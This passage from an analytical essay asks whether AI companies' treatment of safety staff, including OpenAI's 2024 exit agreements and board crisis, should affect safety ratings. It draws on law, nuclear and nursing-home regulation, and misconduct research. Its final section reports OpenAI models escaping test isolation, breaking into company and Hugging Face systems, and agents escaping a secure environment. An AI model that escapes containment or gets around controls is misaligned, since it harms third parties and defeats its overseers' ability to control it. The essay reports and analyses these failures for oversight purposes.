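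Counting only episodes that affect safety decisions also partly answers the worry that ratings penalize companies for hiring outspoken researchers. If a company employs a hundred such researchers and five resign in protest, its rating doesn't fall unless what they report turns out to be true.

Unexplained resignations are harder to rate, because a non-disparagement clause may be why nobody explained them. A rater who ignored both the resignations and the clause would reward the company for silencing people. The first question covers this case if the rater knows about the clause.

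Pay and harassment disputes usually fail all four questions. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its whistleblowing policy. It classes fraud and harassment as "Misconduct", which it investigates formally. "AI Safety Concerns" go through a different review, in which compliance staff and experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. However, OpenAI also classes retaliation as misconduct, even when the person punished had raised a safety concern. A rater therefore can't rely on a company's label for a dispute and has to find out what the employee was trying to report.

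### The board crisis

The answers for the board crisis depend on which act the rater is judging. Dismissing Sam Altman was not in itself a lapse, because directors are entitled to remove a chief executive they distrust, and doing so could equally be a sign that oversight was working. A rater can't answer any of the four questions from WilmerHale's finding about the directors' motives.

Altman's return is harder to judge. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, lost their board seats. One rater might say that this weakened the body with the most authority over safety, because later directors would know that two directors who challenged him had lost their seats. Another might reply that the board kept its legal powers and OpenAI added a Safety and Security Committee six months later. They disagree about whether authority means the legal power to act or a realistic ability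 to use that power. A rater should choose one meaning in advance and apply it to every company.

Mira Murati's testimony is the closest match to the fourth question. If Altman told her, wrongly, that the legal department had exempted a model from safety review, he misled someone responsible for getting it reviewed. The episode would count even though she made sure the review took place. But the court never ruled on whether her account was accurate.

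A cautious rater would therefore leave out the dismissal and list Murati's account as disputed. A rater who accepts sworn testimony as sufficient would take off marks based on that account. The four questions show that the two raters disagree about how much proof to require, but don't settle how much is enough.

### Where the law draws the line

California's SB 53 deals separately with dangerous events involving models and with the treatment of staff who report danger. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

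- somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

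A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

None of the three OpenAI episodes would meet this definition. But the whistleblower provisions forbid developers from making certain contracts even if no incident follows. California's legislators thus treated blocking information as wrong in itself, which supports asking the first of the four questions.

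The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This resembles the fourth question, but the ban applies to statements by "a frontier developer", and it is doubtful whether that covers an executive misleading the company's own directors. SB 53 does help directors in another way, by requiring large developers to inform them at least once a quarter of concerns that staff have raised through the internal channel. Any director accused in a report is excluded from that update.

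The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows California's definitions almost word for word. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A large developer that fails to do so can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. These fines don't apply to violations of the whistleblower section, though the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies.

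Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates as an improvement on California's law, but California already requires both. The more important addition for raters is an annual independent audit, required from 2028. Auditors will have to assess whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power, and companies will have to publish a redacted version of the report. That would give raters much better evidence on the second question than they have now.

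The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further into workplace culture. Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include staff who say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take information to the authorities. Measure 8.2 requires a company's governing bodies to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have suitable resources, including computing power, so it would cover a dispute like the one over the Superalignment team's share. The Code covers serious incidents under a separate commitment. Both measures concern only systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, so neither would cover an ordinary pay dispute.

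A rater can't simply deduct marks whenever a company breaks the law, because companies face different laws. The Future of Life Institute notes that China has no framework for protecting AI safety whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine says that New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, although the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in some respects.

### OpenAI's 2024 terms under current law

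SB 53 would now forbid some of what OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The statute also forbids contracts that stop them from making reports protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers violations of any law.

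| Term in the 2024 agreements | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Lifelong ban on criticism | Unlawful if it stops a covered employee from making a protected report |
| Secrecy about the agreement | Probably unlawful if it stops a covered employee from reporting an illegal agreement to the authorities |
| Company consent before giving information to federal authorities (alleged) | Unlawful if it stops a covered employee from making a protected report |
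| Loss of vested equity, or of the chance to sell it, for refusing to sign | Outside SB 53, unless the company is punishing a protected report |
| General release of legal claims | Outside SB 53 |

The definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former staff, and some people may no longer have been OpenAI employees when they signed. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. The institute also finds it unclear whether "covered employee" means a few safety specialists or a large share of the workforce.

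SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to journalists, though a leak to a journalist made OpenAI drop its terms. It also doesn't protect communication with an outside evaluator such as METR, which Tomek Korbak says was the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him. EU law offers broader protection. According to OpenAI's policy, it covers former employees and contractors, and it also covers people who go to the media in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

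Other US laws may prohibit more of the 2024 terms. The Future of Life Institute reports that the federal National Labor Relations Board ruled some of Meta's broad non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal. But a rater has good reason to count even a lawful clause that silences safety staff, because it restricts the same information as an unlawful one.

### How the US nuclear regulator assesses the right to speak up

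The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide how much it should count against a reactor operator when workers are afraid to raise safety concerns. It wants operators to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", which NRC's *Safety Culture* defines as one in which "employees are encouraged to raise safety concerns" and managers review those concerns promptly and report back. NRC guidance calls this an expectation that is "not required by regulation".

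McKenna (2023) explains in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* that the NRC mostly considers the work environment when something else has gone wrong. If inspectors find a valve that an operator failed to maintain, they rate how serious the finding is and can then label it with a contributing cause from one of three areas: human performance, the way the plant finds and fixes problems, or the safety conscious work environment. The number and seriousness of the findings, not the labels, determine the plant's column in the Action Matrix, a table that sets how closely the NRC supervises the plant.

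The NRC examines a plant's safety culture more closely as the plant moves into higher-numbered columns. In column 3, the NRC decides whether the plant needs a specific evaluation of its safety culture, and in column 4, the NRC does its own evaluation. Two findings rated "White", a level that calls for extra attention from the regulator, could put a plant in column 3 until 2015, when the threshold rose to three.

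Inspectors check for some problems before equipment fails. They sample the work environment at every plant every two years, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup*, and can return for a closer look if a pattern emerges.

A rater of AI companies who copied the labelling rule would start from a lapse, such as xAI releasing Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised, and then ask whether staff had known and been afraid to object. Under this rule, which is stricter than the four-question test, OpenAI's exit agreements would not have counted against the company in May 2024, because nobody had connected them to a failed test or a dangerous release.

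The NRC was deliberately cautious. After the discovery of damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, its commissioners asked for more attention to culture but rejected a regulation on it. They also told staff to use inspectors' observations instead of surveying plant employees, so that findings would be more objective. The Future of Life Institute, which has no inspectors, asks for a survey instead.

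McKenna's team examined 15 years of data and found that the system worked very well at plants in column 4. At plants in the first two columns, inspectors could often spot signs of a weak culture, but the NRC sometimes struggled to get the operator to act before performance declined. Among other changes, the team proposed a regular culture assessment at every plant, which it estimated would take 60 to 80 inspection hours. Waiting for a finding avoids many arguments about relevance, but the warning may come too late. For a rater of AI companies, it would probably come even later, since the rater has nobody inside the company.

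### How nursing-home ratings score staff turnover

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a US government agency, rates nursing homes from one to five stars. It publishes an overall rating and separate star ratings for health inspections, staffing and quality measures. CMS's *Five Star State-Level Cut Point Tables* (2026) still uses this structure.

CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) describes a staffing rating based on six measures. Three cover the hours of nursing care that residents receive. The other three are the percentage of all nursing staff who left over twelve months, the percentage of registered nurses who left, and the number of administrators who left. CMS adds up the points a home earns on each measure and compares the total with fixed thresholds to award one to five stars. A five-star staffing rating raises a home's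 overall rating. Until July 2022, a four-star staffing rating did too.

CMS counts a nurse's departure regardless of the reason, whether the nurse retired or resigned in protest, which the four-question filter would forbid. CMS can do this because every home has to submit payroll data, so the figures are comparable whether or not journalists write about a home. Under changes that CMS set for April 2024, a home that submits no data or wrong data gets the lowest possible score on the turnover measures. Whether high turnover leads to worse care is a separate question for research.

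A rater could use a similar measure for AI companies, such as the percentage of safety researchers who left in the past year. This measure would suit a separate governance score well, and raters would not have to interpret resignation letters. But there is no payroll data for AI safety teams, and there is no equivalent of Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI at its competitors.

CMS has useful rules for problems that AI ratings also face. It displays inspection findings that a nursing home is disputing but leaves them out of the score until the dispute ends. If a complaint inspection and a standard inspection find the same deficiency within 15 days of each other, CMS usually counts it once, at the higher severity. CMS also published turnover figures for six months before scoring them, according to its *Five-Star Quality Rating System* page.

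Under the rule for disputed findings, Murati's account would appear beside OpenAI's grade without lowering it. The problem is that her account could stay unscored permanently. A nursing home's dispute goes through a process that ends with a decision, but there may never be a decision about whether Murati or Altman is right.

### Whether raters can find a safety link in anything

Someone determined to count an episode can usually connect it to safety. An unfair performance review in the sales department might frighten other employees, one of them might be a safety engineer, and the engineer might then keep quiet about a failed test. If each of these three steps independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 34%. Raters can guard against such arguments by requiring evidence for every step. Linking the exit agreements to safety takes only one step,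 from a ban on criticism to a restriction on criticism about safety, and the documents prove that step.

This doesn't help when people disagree about what safety includes. For example, an AI engineer says Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work. The Future of Life Institute scores the military use of AI as a current harm, so by its definition he was objecting to a safety decision. A rater concerned only with accidents and loss of control would see a political dispute. Both could apply the four questions honestly and get different answers.

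A very narrow standard also has drawbacks, as critics of SB 53 have pointed out. The Institute for Law & AI worries that potential whistleblowers will stay silent because they can't tell whether a danger is large enough to qualify, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would seem to fall short. In *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one critic complained to the San Francisco Public Press that the protection had been "winnowed down to only certain people".

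Raters can use a looser standard than legislators because a wrong answer lowers a company's grade rather than exposing it to a fine. They can also test how loose the standard is by having two reviewers separately answer the four questions for the same twenty episodes. If the reviewers often disagreed about whether an episode "weakened" somebody's authority, the rater would need to define that word more carefully before using it in a score.

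### Whether readers ignore separate scores

A separate governance score may have little effect if nobody looks at it. eWeek put the top overall grade, a C+, in its headline about the July 2026 index, and most readers will remember a single letter more easily than six. The NRC's experience supports this concern, because operators did not always respond to concerns about culture before their plant's performance declined.

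This matters less to some readers. An investor or regulator interested in a company's governance can look up its governance grade, which would be more useful to them than an average. A business choosing a chatbot may have good reason to skip the governance grade.

A rater who wants governance to influence everyone could let only an extreme result affect the overall grade, much as CMS adds a star only for the best staffing. For example, a company that currently forbids its staff to report safety problems might be capped at a C overall, however well its models tested. OpenAI would have faced that cap until it dropped its non-disparagement clause in May 2024. This approach gives up the strict separation of the two scores. It also makes the filter more important, because without one an unproven complaint from a sales department could cap a company's whole grade.

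## Whether such conduct predicts accidents and misconduct in other industries

The AI Safety Index grades nine companies, too few to show whether companies that mistreat staff tend to act unsafely later. A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from 0 for no relation to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. In a sample of nine, two unrelated things will show a correlation above 0.67 or below −0.67 about one time in twenty, so a real but moderate correlation of 0.3 would look no different from chance. Researchers have much larger samples in nuclear power, nursing homes and listed companies.

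Studies of other industries test three separate predictions: that companies where staff are afraid to speak up have more accidents, that organisations that lose staff do worse work, and that companies that cheat in one area also cheat in others. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because a finding about nurses who quit, for example, doesn't show whether a company that underpays its workers also falsifies its accounts.

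### Freedom to speak up and later harm

The closest parallel to the AI question comes from nuclear power. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a 2010 survey of staff at 63 US nuclear sites, 97% of those in operation. An average of 46 people per site rated their agreement with statements on nine topics, including training, management's commitment to safety and willingness to raise concerns. One statement on the last topic was about whether people felt safe telling their supervisor about their own mistakes. The researchers compared each site's average answers with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011.

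The table shows the correlations with the 2011 measures. A negative number means sites with better survey answers had fewer problems the next year, and "n.s." (not significant) marks a result too weak to rule out chance.

| Problem in 2011 | Overall culture score | Willingness to raise concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.36 | −0.38 |
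| Inspection findings with a wider cause | −0.20 (n.s.) | −0.10 (n.s.) |
| Findings caused by human performance | −0.12 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Findings caused by poor problem-solving | −0.27 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Unresolved patterns of findings | −0.26 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.30 | −0.24 (n.s.) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.45 | −0.36 |
| Human error rate | −0.22 (n.s.) | −0.16 (n.s.) |
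| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.31 | −0.23 (n.s.) |
| Workplace accident rate | −0.25 (n.s.) | −0.21 (n.s.) |

The overall score predicted seven of the eleven problems. It accounted for only 7% to 20% of the differences between sites on each of those seven, a share calculated by squaring the correlation.

Willingness to raise concerns is the topic closest to the track-record indicator in the AI Safety Index, and it predicted only three problems. One of them, complaints to the regulator, is almost the same measure, because staff who trust their managers have less reason to go to the regulator. Sites where people felt freer to speak also had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns the following year. This result is more informative, because such shutdowns usually follow an unexpected event.

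Fear of speaking up may not have caused the shutdowns, though. Sites where staff were willing to raise concerns also tended to have managers who were committed to safety (a correlation of 0.81). When Morrow and colleagues analyzed all nine topics together, willingness to raise concerns had no significant relation of its own with any of the problems. But with only 63 sites and nine overlapping topics, that analysis had little chance of separating them. Fear may be a symptom of poor management, which causes shutdowns in other ways. A rater could still treat fear as a warning sign, but a company that reduced only the fear, for instance by rewriting a contract, might be no safer.

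The study also used only one survey and followed the sites for only one further year. The survey results were more consistently related to performance in 2010 than in 2011, which would make sense if bad performance had made staff gloomy rather than the reverse. The outcomes were mostly small failures, since serious nuclear accidents are too rare to study in this way.

Research on injuries in other workplaces has found similar figures. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. These mostly concern safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety. Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's climate and its safety outcomes, based on six studies. Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24 for injury rates, based on eleven. Clarke (2006) found a correlation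 with a magnitude of 0.22 across 25 studies of accidents before the survey, and 0.35 across six studies of accidents after it. The six are important because accidents that happened after the survey can't have influenced its answers.

A rater would see a somewhat weaker relation than these averages, because the researchers adjusted them upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires, while a rater has to work with imprecise information.

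Some studies that followed workplaces over time did not find that safety climate predicted accidents. Neal and Griffin (2006) tracked work groups for five years. A good climate led to safer behaviour, and safer behaviour was followed by fewer accidents the next year, but climate did not predict the accident rate. Mearns and colleagues (2003) studied 13 offshore oil and gas installations. Those with better climates tended to have fewer accidents, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

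These researchers all surveyed workers directly, including workers at sites that had never been in the news. AI raters mostly have press reports and lawsuits, which reveal less about how ordinary engineers feel. If the survey results apply to AI companies at all, a rater using news reports should expect a weaker correlation than the researchers found.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

Many internal complaints may not mean that a company has many problems. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million reports that staff made through internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies faced fewer lawsuits when more employees used the hotline, gave more detail and saw managers follow up, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. A rise of one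 standard deviation in use of the system, roughly the difference between an average company and one with clearly above-average use, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years.

In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, an earlier summary of the research, Stubben and Welch (2018) concluded that a high number of reports indicates that managers are trying to deal with trouble early. They compared companies to families with teenagers. A family whose teenager brings up problems at the dinner table doesn't necessarily have the most problems, and it is likely to handle them better.

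At nuclear sites, by contrast, complaints to the regulator were associated with worse survey scores. The two results are compatible if staff complain outside the company when they have given up on their managers. A rater should therefore treat an open letter or a leak very differently from a report to a company's own safety channel, and be wary of penalising a company that discloses many internal reports.

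Stubben and Welch's result is limited as evidence about AI safety. It concerns lawsuits rather than accidents, and many lawsuits are about employment or money. Companies also weren't randomly assigned busy hotlines, so managers who encourage reports may be more careful in general, or better at settling disputes before anyone sues. The study measured how much people used the hotlines, which is only indirect evidence of how companies treated the people who used them.

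A whistleblowing hotline may do little if the company doesn't act on the reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which its authors believe is usual in practice. They warn that such a system may make a company appear compliant when misconduct is common. A laboratory experiment can establish cause more firmly than a comparison of companies, but its participants don't risk their careers by speaking up.

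### Boeing and the choice of cases after an accident

Boeing is a persuasive example of the link between employees' fear of speaking up and accidents. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2016, Boeing had surveyed employees who checked its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to figures later published by a US House of Representatives committee, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

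A law Congress passed in response to the crashes required the FAA to convene a panel of outside and government experts. In February 2024, the panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of employees who acted for the FAA, which made it harder for managers to retaliate against them, but the panel found that managers could still do so through salaries and furlough rankings. Seven weeks before the report, a plug filling an unused doorway had blown off a 737 MAX 9 in flight.

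The 2016 survey is the most useful part of the Boeing case for a rater, because Boeing collected the answers two years before the first crash. They would have given outsiders a real warning if outsiders had seen them, but without the same survey at other manufacturers, nobody can say whether 29% was unusually high. The panel's findings have a similar limitation, since Congress ordered the review after the crashes and the experts examined Boeing's culture without comparing manufacturers that had accidents with those that didn't.

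The crashes also had a specific technical cause. A fault in a single sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down. Fear would have contributed if people who understood the danger kept quiet or managers ignored them. A general finding that staff feared retaliation doesn't establish that either happened.

After an accident, almost any unattractive decision can look like a warning. Raghunandan (2021), in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment*, notes that Boeing sharply restricted overtime pay in 2016 to cut costs, and that some workers saw this as a pay cut. After Boeing's later crashes, a writer could easily present the restriction as an early sign that the company put money before safety. But many companies cut overtime, and most of them never have a disaster.

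The same problem affects longer lists of cases. Morrow and colleagues name five accidents in which investigators blamed weak safety culture, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Investigators had no reason to look as hard at the oil rigs and reactors where nothing went wrong. If most of those had the same weaknesses, the weaknesses would be useless for predicting accidents. The survey of nuclear sites is better evidence than the Boeing story because it measured nearly every US site before anyone knew how the next year would turn out.

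### Staff turnover and the quality of care

Nursing homes are well suited to research on staff departures because the US government collects payroll data from them. The editorial *Evidence Base for the Future of Nursing Homes* states that quality suffers when nursing staff leave. Replacements need time to learn what the departing nurses knew about the home and its residents.

A correlation between turnover and poor care would not prove this explanation. Bad managers might drive nurses away and also run the nursing home badly. Nurses might leave because the care is already poor. Low pay could make both problems worse by encouraging experienced staff to leave and making good replacements harder to hire.

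Researchers can separate cause from correlation with an instrumental variable, which in this case must change turnover but have no other effect on care. Antwi and Bowblis (2018) used local unemployment rates to study nursing homes in California during and around the Great Recession. When unemployment is high, nurses have fewer other jobs to go to and are less likely to quit, whoever manages their home. They estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in nurse turnover caused 2.2 more deficiencies at each annual inspection, an increase of about 19%. The ordinary correlation implied an increase of only about 1%.

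An estimated effect is rarely so much larger than the correlation. Some departures may improve a home, such as when a good manager dismisses careless staff, and these would hide the harm from others. Errors in turnover records would also weaken the correlation. According to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, even the official measures now drawn from payroll data miss a growing number of short-term workers.

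The larger estimate depends on the assumption that unemployment affects care only through turnover, which is doubtful. A recession also gives nursing homes better applicants to choose from, and it may change their budgets. If better applicants improved care, the estimate would wrongly include that improvement in the effect of lower turnover.

*Heterogeneous effects of nursing staff wages on turnover* (Pradhan, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2026) uses an instrumental variable to examine whether wages affect turnover, with 37,254 observations from 2021 to 2023. It is about why nurses leave, so it can't show that care gets worse afterwards.

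The California result suggests that departures can do damage whatever the reasons for them. If the same is true of AI safety teams, a company that loses half its safety researchers has a problem even if they all left happily. But nursing homes are an uncertain guide to AI companies. Residents receive worse care as soon as a shift has too few experienced nurses, whereas an AI company can keep running a safety test after its designer has left if someone has documented or automated it. The loss might show only when a new model needs a test that nobody has designed.

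Nursing-home research also can't show that a resignation reveals a company's character, which many people inferred from the departures at OpenAI. A home where 60% of nurses leave may be short of experienced staff even if its managers have been honest.

### One kind of misconduct and another

Raghunandan tested whether companies that cheat their workers also cheat their investors. The study covers large US listed companies outside finance from 2004 to 2015. It measures wage theft, such as refusing to pay overtime or making staff under-report their hours, using cases the US Department of Labor penalised. It measures financial misconduct using Securities and Exchange Commission actions and settled shareholder lawsuits.

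Across 12,071 company-years, Raghunandan found no significant relation between a company underpaying staff in a given year and misleading investors around that year. The study mainly compared each company with itself at other times, so it provides less evidence on whether some companies are permanently worse than others.

The overall result combines the periods before and after regulators caught the wage theft. While it went undetected, companies were 1.8 percentage points less likely to commit financial misconduct, compared with an average rate of 4%. After detection, the likelihood rose by 2.1 points, for a net increase of 0.3 points, from about 4.0% to 4.3%. Raghunandan accurately describes this as 7.5% more likely, but the absolute difference is tiny. Both estimates are also uncertain by about two points either way, so the true net effect could easily be zero.

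Raghunandan's explanation is that companies treat wage theft and misleading investors as substitutes. A company under pressure to report good profits can save money by underpaying staff. Once regulators catch it, underpaying becomes riskier because repeat offenders face more inspections and higher penalties, so some companies mislead investors instead. Raghunandan found that one kind of misconduct tended to replace the other, whereas someone who inferred bad character from the wage theft would expect both at once.

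Pressure and penalties also affected wage theft. Companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts were 13.7% more likely to commit it. After court rulings that made executives less personally liable, wage theft at companies in the affected regions rose by four percentage points (the overall average was 9.4%). It fell by about two points after rulings that made executives more liable. If conduct depended mainly on executives' characters, a change in the law wouldn't have made so much difference. Companies with worse records of complying with other laws did commit more wage theft, so there are some lasting differences between companies.

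An earlier version of Raghunandan's work, *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019), reported that companies committed wage theft and financial misconduct at the same time. It also found more wage theft and more worker-safety violations when companies were at risk of missing a profit target. The two versions agree about the role of financial pressure but differ on whether cheating workers and cheating investors occur together. A relation that appears in one version of an analysis and not in the next is a poor basis for deducting points from a safety rating.

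Executives' private behaviour may be more revealing. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) examined senior executives' legal records, which could include offences as minor as traffic violations, and whether they owned luxury goods such as expensive cars. Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud at work. Those who owned luxury goods were not more likely to commit fraud themselves, but when the chief executive owned such goods, other insiders committed more fraud and made more serious accounting errors.

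This is the best evidence here that conduct in one part of life can predict conduct in another, but it concerns financial reporting, where executives can profit personally from deception, and it relies on frauds that the authorities discovered. It gives mixed support to Todor Markov's argument that someone who lies about contracts probably lies about safety too. Executives' legal records were linked to their own dishonesty, but their luxury goods were not, although an observer might see both as signs of bad character.

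Employees may notice a problem before a violation becomes public. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) analysed anonymous employer reviews on Glassdoor. They found words that were more common in reviews of companies that later broke the law, then used these words to predict violations at companies they had held back for testing. The words improved predictions even after the researchers accounted for company size, financial performance, industry, press coverage and earlier violations. They were most useful for predicting violations several years ahead at companies with little history of them.

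Adding the reviews improved the predictions of Campbell and Shang's model only slightly. Given a random pair of companies, one that went on to violate the law repeatedly and one that did not, the model correctly ranked the repeat violator as riskier 80.0% of the time without the reviews and 81.7% of the time with them. For criminal violations, the figure rose from 78.7% to 80.7%, but the increase was not statistically significant. A company's previous violations contributed about as much to the predictions of repeat offending as all the review text together. A rater with limited time would therefore do well to start with a company's past lapses.

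The violations also included underpayment, discrimination and breaches of workplace safety rules. When reviewers complain about unpaid overtime and the authorities later penalise the company for it, the reviews are early evidence of existing misconduct, but they aren't evidence that one kind of misconduct leads to another.

Star ratings were less informative than the text of employees' reviews. Before the fake accounts scandal at Wells Fargo became widely known, some employees wrote about unrealistic sales goals but still gave the bank's culture four or five stars out of five. They may not have connected the pressure with a risk of fraud. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports somewhat better results for overall company ratings, which were 0.20 standard deviations lower while a company was committing financial misconduct and helped to predict it. The fall was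 concentrated among staff who were likely to know more, such as managers and those working in the company's headquarters state. A drop of that size is visible in an average over many companies, but would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation at just one.

### How a real correlation misclassifies companies

Suppose that 30 of 100 AI companies mistreat staff who raise concerns. All the numbers in this example are invented. Over the next few years, 30 of the 100 have a serious safety lapse, divided as follows.

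| | Later lapse | No lapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistreats staff | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Does not mistreat staff | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Mistreatment is a warning sign here. Half of the companies that mistreat staff have a lapse, more than double the 21% rate among the others. The correlation is 0.29, similar to many of those in the nuclear study.

A rater who labels companies by how they treat staff will still make many mistakes. If the rater labels the 30 companies that mistreat staff as unsafe and the other 70 as safe, 30 labels will be wrong, because 15 of the companies labelled unsafe will have no lapse and 15 of those labelled safe will have one. A rater who knew nothing about the treatment of staff would also make 30 mistakes by labelling all 100 companies as safe.

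Rarer events produce more false alarms. Suppose that only four of the 100 companies have a major accident, two from each group. Mistreatment still more than doubles the risk, from 2.9% to 6.7%. But 28 of the 30 companies that the rater labels dangerous never have a major accident.

The same information is more useful for comparing companies than for labelling them. If a rater picks one company at random from each group in the first version of the example, there is a 39% chance that only the company that mistreats staff has a lapse, and an 11% chance that only the other one does. A rater who ranked the company that mistreats staff lower would be right more than three times as often as wrong, but in half of all comparisons both companies would have a lapse or neither would.

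## Whether the episodes predicted later safety conduct at AI companies

In mid-2024, a rater could have marked OpenAI down for its exit agreements, its board crisis and the loss of its safety researchers, expecting it to handle safety worse than its competitors. By December 2026, OpenAI had weakened safety commitments and lost control of its own models, but it had also done better than most competitors on several measures. A rater who compared companies by their 2024 controversies would also have been badly wrong about xAI.

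### Five outcomes to check

Someone looking back for confirmation will always find some, so it helps to fix the outcomes before looking at the evidence. Five are reasonably easy to check:

- whether the company tested its models properly before release
- whether it kept its safety commitments
- whether its models caused serious incidents
- whether it disclosed test results and problems promptly
- whether it ever delayed a release for safety reasons

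The forecast also has to compare companies. If every leading company broke a promise, correctly predicting that OpenAI would break one did not help a rater rank the companies.

### What fits the forecast

The earliest evidence concerns testing and disclosure. In April 2025, amid reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, critics accused the company of lowering its standards to release models faster and of publishing safety reports late, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The complaint about reports is easier for outsiders to check. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Two months earlier, the company's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) had listed "transparent reporting"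 among the ways it was advancing safety.

OpenAI also revised its safety framework that April. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable protections. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

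Max Tegmark told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change in the update, which dropped the requirement to test fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use). Goldman and Kahn report that Adler still welcomed the update overall and that other experts praised its clearer risk categories.

The clause on competitors is limited evidence for the forecast, because it permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but doesn't show that OpenAI has done so. It also doesn't distinguish OpenAI from its main competitors. By July 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges too, and the Future of Life Institute noted that some of the four companies had tied their pledges to what competitors do.

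The strongest support came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

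OpenAI tightened its controls, but they soon failed again. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had escaped a secure test environment on the weekend of 19 September. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model had gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Young (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* that OpenAI also apologised that month for its response to AI breaches of Australian government systems.

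A safety rating should warn about failures like these, but they may not be unique to OpenAI. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* linked to an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents. Without a count for each company, nobody can say whether OpenAI had a disproportionate number.

It is also doubtful that the 2024 scandals predicted these failures. An exit agreement has no obvious connection with how securely a company isolates a model under test. Jan Leike's complaint was much more relevant, because he said OpenAI was neglecting security and monitoring, among other things. The Future of Life Institute also gave relevant advice in July 2026, when it recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using new models internally before staff used them widely. It had stopped collecting evidence in early June, before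 the Hugging Face incident became public. Specific criticism of OpenAI's procedures therefore predicted the failures better than general doubts about its character, though it is easy to pick out the right warning afterwards.

### What does not fit

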